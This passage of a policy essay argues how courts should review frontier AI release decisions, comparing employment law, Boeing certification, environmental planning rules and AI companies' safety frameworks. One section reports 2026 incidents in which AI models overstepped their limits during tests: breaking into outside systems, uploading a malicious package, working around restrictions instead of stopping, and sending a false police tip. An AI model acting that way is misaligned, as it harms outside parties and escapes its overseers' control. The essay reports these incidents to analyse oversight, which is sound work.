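| Below critical harm | A record, reasons and monitoring | Fixed thresholds and outside tests as well |
| Critical harm | All eight checks, and approval by the independent committee or the outside body | Every check except withdrawal, and approval by both |
| More than the firm could ever pay for | All eight checks, and approval by both | No light review: the firm must always prove the merits |

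Supporters of open models will dislike the bottom right corner, and they can fairly say that many people benefit from published weights. But it covers only the few models that could do enormous damage, and a developer could still publish one if it proved its case, perhaps by showing that an equally dangerous model was already online. Somebody other than the developer should decide which row a model belongs in, based on tests of what it can do.

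### The invented firm's two releases

The invented firm is worth $500bn, and its model could do $2 trillion of harm. If the firm offers the model only through its own servers, where it can withdraw the model, it needs all eight checks and both approvals. Suppose that in January the firm accepted these conditions and agreed to do further testing before release if the risk was above 1 in 1,000, and that in May its tests put the risk at 1 in 500.

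In one version of events, the firm raises the threshold to 1 in 400 in June, and its chief executive, who has a launch bonus, approves the release. Two evaluators who put the risk at 1 in 100 are moved to another project. The firm has failed at least three checks, so it must prove that the release was right. On its own estimate, testing would save society $2bn, the same amount it would cost the firm and its users. On the evaluators' estimate, testing would save $10bn. A judge who can't tell which estimate is right has to rule against the firm, because it has the burden of proof.

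In the other version, the firm leaves the threshold alone and takes the problem to the committee and the outside body, along with the rival's test results and a written answer to the two evaluators, who still work on the model. Both bodies approve. The firm releases the same model in June, and the court accepts its decision.

Identical releases can get opposite results, even though strangers face the same danger either way, because in one case nobody without a stake had looked at the firm's estimate. Judges can't reliably compare the two estimates, but they can tell whether someone capable and disinterested has looked at each one.

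Whether the firm tries to earn the light review depends on what happens if it doesn't. Suppose getting the two approvals takes a month, which costs the firm about $330m in delay, and failing the checks exposes it to a court order to wait three months, which costs $1bn. The firm then gains from seeking approval only if it thinks the chance of such an order is above one in three. Deference is a valuable reward only if a costly order is likely without it, and no American court has yet ordered a developer to wait.

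### When a perfect process shouldn't be enough

A firm could pass every check and still make a decision the law ought to reject. On the original figures, delay is worth $1bn to society and costs the firm $0.5bn. Its staff could set that out accurately, record every objection, and release the model anyway because that is better for shareholders. So the checks need a rule about what counts as a good reason, and that rule has to give harm to outsiders as much weight as harm to the firm.

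Good process should also not protect every decision. Even after MFW, a Delaware court can strike down a deal so one-sided that no sensible person would have agreed to it. A similar limit for AI should count everyone's losses. At a risk of 1 in 500, sensible people could disagree about releasing the invented model. At 1 in 50, three months of testing would save $20bn and cost the firm and its users $2bn, and a committee that approved the release would have failed at its job, however well it documented its decision. Judges might use this limit to reopen every decision they disliked, so it should apply only when the two figures are that far apart on every estimate the record supports.

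Approval should also expire when the facts change. If attackers got through the model's filters forty times in its first month on sale, the June decision would still have been reasonable when the firm made it, but the firm would need a new decision to keep selling the model.

A firm's good process shouldn't settle whether injured people are compensated. A reviewer may accept that a release was reasonable and still think it unfair to leave the losses with those who happened to suffer them. The United States already separates these questions for vaccines. A small tax on each dose funds compensation for people with recognised injuries, who don't have to prove that anyone was wrong to give them the vaccine.

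## Does checking the process make decisions safer?

Process-based review works only if careful procedures lead to safer decisions and reviewers can tell a careful firm from one that has merely filled in the forms. Nobody has tried it on AI deployment for long enough to know. Other fields have used it for decades, with mixed results.

### Judges who didn't ask whether a policy worked

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American employers adopted anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations, although the law didn't explicitly require them. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly treated a policy's existence as evidence of fairness without asking whether it worked.

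Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same sample in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* to study how this deference affected who won. By 1999, trial judges were deferring in more than 35% of opinions, up from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s. Appeal judges never deferred in this way before 1980, but did so in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s. In one case from 2000, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her, but her employer's policy told her to complain first to that supervisor. The judge acknowledged this flaw but ruled for the company, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

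Each policy that a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything, compared with about 70% for each policy that a judge examined and found adequate. Employers therefore gained almost as much from an unexamined policy as from one found adequate.

Krieger and colleagues can't prove that deference caused employees' losses, since a judge who had already decided against the employee might cite a policy to support the ruling. But the link between deference and losses was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in rulings before trial, where judges aren't allowed to draw inferences against the employee.

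The sample is old, and employment law differs from product safety, so we can infer little about AI from the percentages. A more worrying finding by Edelman and colleagues is that judges deferred most when the employee had little clout and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motives. Someone hurt by an AI model will often have little clout, and a judge can't observe the model's safety directly either.

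Some of the policies did work. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study of 708 workplaces by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly. It found that plans that made someone responsible for meeting goals increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training did little. A judge who asked for evidence of results could have distinguished those plans from the training.

### An aircraft that passed its checks

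The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane had two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

Until after the first crash, the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, flight software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' input. Boeing made the software more powerful during flight testing, but key FAA certification engineers said they didn't know about the change.

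Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act for it did much of the checking. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, blames weak oversight and faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds if the software activated wrongly, but in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the authorised employees knew about the test and didn't tell the FAA. AirInsight, an aviation trade site, quotes the committee's conclusion that such employees had in several instances "failed to disclose important information to the FAA".

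The committee called the crashes of a "compliant airplane" clear evidence that the system was fundamentally flawed. That goes a little far, because the inspector general credits the FAA with an excellent safety record, and the agency had delegated checks to manufacturers for decades. The inspector general more specifically criticizes the FAA's guidance for not properly covering new technology in an existing aircraft model. Delegation may work well when everyone knows what can go wrong, but each frontier AI system is new technology.

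After the door-plug accident of January 2024, the FAA sent its own inspectors to examine Boeing's production, and Boeing failed 33 of their 89 product audits. The inspectors examined the work itself rather than Boeing's account of it, which the FAA could have had them do before the accident.

### Plants that had to write a plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. The Massachusetts law didn't require factories to carry out their plans. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants and compared those in states with such laws to those in other states. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more, and more often changed their production to create less waste.

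Bennear's study found that certain kinds of toxic pollution fell 30% more in states with planning laws than in states without them, according to *When Management-Based Regulation Goes Global*, an article in The Regulatory Review by the law professor Cary Coglianese. But the gains tapered off after about six years. Coglianese and Jennifer Nash interviewed managers in Massachusetts, who had made the cheapest and easiest changes first. For quite a few of them, planning had since become mostly paperwork.

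*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, which covers nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years, also finds a benefit. It estimates that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced pollution by 11–15%. All of these figures depend on plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* adds that monitoring programmes could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports.

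If AI followed the same course, laws that require safety frameworks would do most of their good in the first few years. But AI might follow a different course, because each new model brings new risks and probably some new cheap ways to reduce them.

US slaughterhouses offer a test of planning combined with measurement. From 1998, the Department of Agriculture required them to identify where meat could become contaminated and plan how to prevent it. It also tested the meat for salmonella. The share of chicken samples that tested positive fell from 20% before the rule to about 10% in 2000. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the department couldn't shut a meat processor merely for failing the salmonella tests, and by 2005 more than 16% of chicken samples were testing positive. The department then started grading plants by their test results, and in 2008 it began publishing the names of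 weaker ones. That year about 7% of samples tested positive.

The plans were compulsory throughout, so they can't explain the rise or the second fall. The department didn't design its sampling to track national rates, and other things changed too, but the timing suggests that plants took results more seriously when those results had consequences.

Evidence on safety cases is thinner. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* explains that when a rule's main purpose is to prevent disasters that are already rare, it is very hard to tell whether the rule works. Counting small accidents doesn't solve this problem. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had gone seven years without a serious injury when it exploded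 in 2010, killing 11 people. Similarly, an AI developer that receives few complaints about its model may have avoided only ordinary harms.

Safety cases can also be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, had supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because the model had flown for 30 years.

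### Do AI developers follow their own frameworks?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and others joined later. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored those twelve against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they would tolerate or named a capability at which they would pause development.

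*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scores 16 companies on public evidence that they did what they promised the Biden administration in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%. A company that did the work without disclosing it would score badly, so the study measures openness as much as compliance.

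Neither study can show whether a company followed its own procedure for a particular release. The evidence on that comes from individual cases and is often ambiguous. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling that version experimental, and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI, which had written the rule, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

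Companies have loosened their safety frameworks at convenient moments. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that the standard no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. Eight days later, it applied the standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic disclosed the change in its list of revisions. A month before the change, OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such move publicly and to check first that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. In 2026, Anthropic went further and stopped promising to keep risk acceptable regardless of what its rivals did.

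Frameworks have also sometimes constrained the companies that wrote them. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra and then put the model in the most serious category of its own framework, which a company that wanted only good publicity would have avoided.

### When tests reached the real world

In 2026, several developers' models got into real outside systems, mostly during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and between July 30 and September 9 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models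 had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

Developers run such tests to find out whether a model is too dangerous to release, so in these cases the safety procedure created the danger. Frameworks mostly cover what a company does with the results. Anthropic's procedure depended on the test environment being isolated, just as Boeing's depended on pilots reacting within four seconds. A reviewer who read only the written procedures would have had no reason to object to either.

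On October 9, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including some sites run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

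OpenAI took about as long to understand the warning signs of the Hugging Face break-in. The reporting deadlines in California and New York wouldn't have shortened either delay, because they start only when a developer learns of an incident. A reviewer should therefore ask how a company would find out that a model had misbehaved, and how long that took last time.

Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the internet before resuming it. These changes look like the easy early fixes made by the factories Bennear studied. But the companies can't see everything a model would do with internet access while it has none, so both will be tempted to restore the connection.

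### What separates a check from a form

Outside reviewers first need access to the systems they are checking. In October, METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, even though the company had just finished strengthening them and had strong reason to look for flaws itself. The FAA's engineers couldn't catch what Boeing missed because they hadn't seen the final version of its software.

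Access is of little use to a reviewer who doesn't understand the evidence. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, which examines offshore drilling and pipelines, concludes that the same type of rule can succeed or fail depending on the problem, the industry and the regulator's staff and budget. Requiring plans suits large operators better, since small gas utilities complained that they lacked the engineers to write them. Frontier developers certainly have the resources to write plans, but it is much less certain that a state attorney general's office can judge them. Even experts lack an agreed standard, since Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing frontier risks. They also warn that some of the industry's emerging practices may undermine established methods.

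The best evidence on auditor independence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied 473 factories for two years. For about half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over a limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

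The researchers changed several things at once, and in the second year also paid auditors for accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. But it strongly supports assigning AI assessors to developers and paying the assessors from a common fund. QinetiQ's failure to read the Nimrod reports shows that an outside adviser also needs someone to check its work.

Penalties have to be large enough for firms to notice. Slaughterhouses seem to have responded to publicity, which would also affect a well-known AI company. California's fines of up to $1m are too small to have the same effect.

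Finally, someone must still be able to review whether the decision was right. In Krieger and colleagues' sample, employees were far more likely to win when a judge examined a policy and found it inadequate. If judges had always examined the policies, employers would have had a good reason to adopt ones that worked. An AI firm has little reason to spend money on anything but documentation if nobody will ever check whether its decision was right.

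### Safety talk and the case for imperfect checks

Some critics think that developers promote safety procedures partly to keep regulators away. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. They argue that evaluations can help companies change the law by making the industry the technical authority and steering governments towards voluntary commitments. In 2023 OpenAI called methods for assessing risk "nascent" and urged governments to help develop them. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, commenting on California's SB 1047, called the same immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". California eventually passed a law that lets developers write their own frameworks.

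Yew and Judge don't claim that the procedures are ineffective, and a self-serving argument can still be correct. Ziosi and colleagues confirm that the science was immature. Anthropic has also since asked California to let courts pause dangerous models, which suggests that it isn't only trying to avoid regulation. The criticism is most persuasive about timing. "Too early" was a reasonable objection in 2024, but a developer can repeat it every year, because each new generation of models makes the science immature again.

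Defenders reply that imperfect checks are better than none. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) offers a framework for deciding when to require planning instead of particular equipment or results. According to The Regulatory Review, planning rules may be the only alternative to doing nothing if regulators can't measure outcomes and firms differ too much for one instruction to suit them all. AI disasters are too rare to measure, but only a few companies build frontier models, and they work in similar ways, so regulators could give some direct instructions. American pipeline operators must write plans for risks that vary from place to place, but they must also protect steel pipes from corrosion by a specified method. After 2026, isolating hacking tests from the internet, and having someone else confirm the isolation, looks like a good candidate for a direct rule.

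Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, recommend seriously considering planning rules but say the rules' results are too unreliable for environmental protection to rely mainly on them. This position is also sensible for AI, because the value of a weak check depends on what the firm gets in return.

Suppose some weak checks cut the hypothetical release's 1 in 500 risk by 5%. They save society $0.2bn on average, so they are worth having if they cost almost nothing. Now suppose that passing them also earns the firm deference, which removes a 1 in 3 chance that a court would order three more months of testing. On the original figures, that testing is worth $1bn to society, so the deference loses the public about $0.33bn on average, more than the checks save. The checks would have to cut the risk by more than about 8%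 to make up for the deference. The judges Edelman studied gave employers similar deference for having policies, without asking whether those policies reduced discrimination at all.
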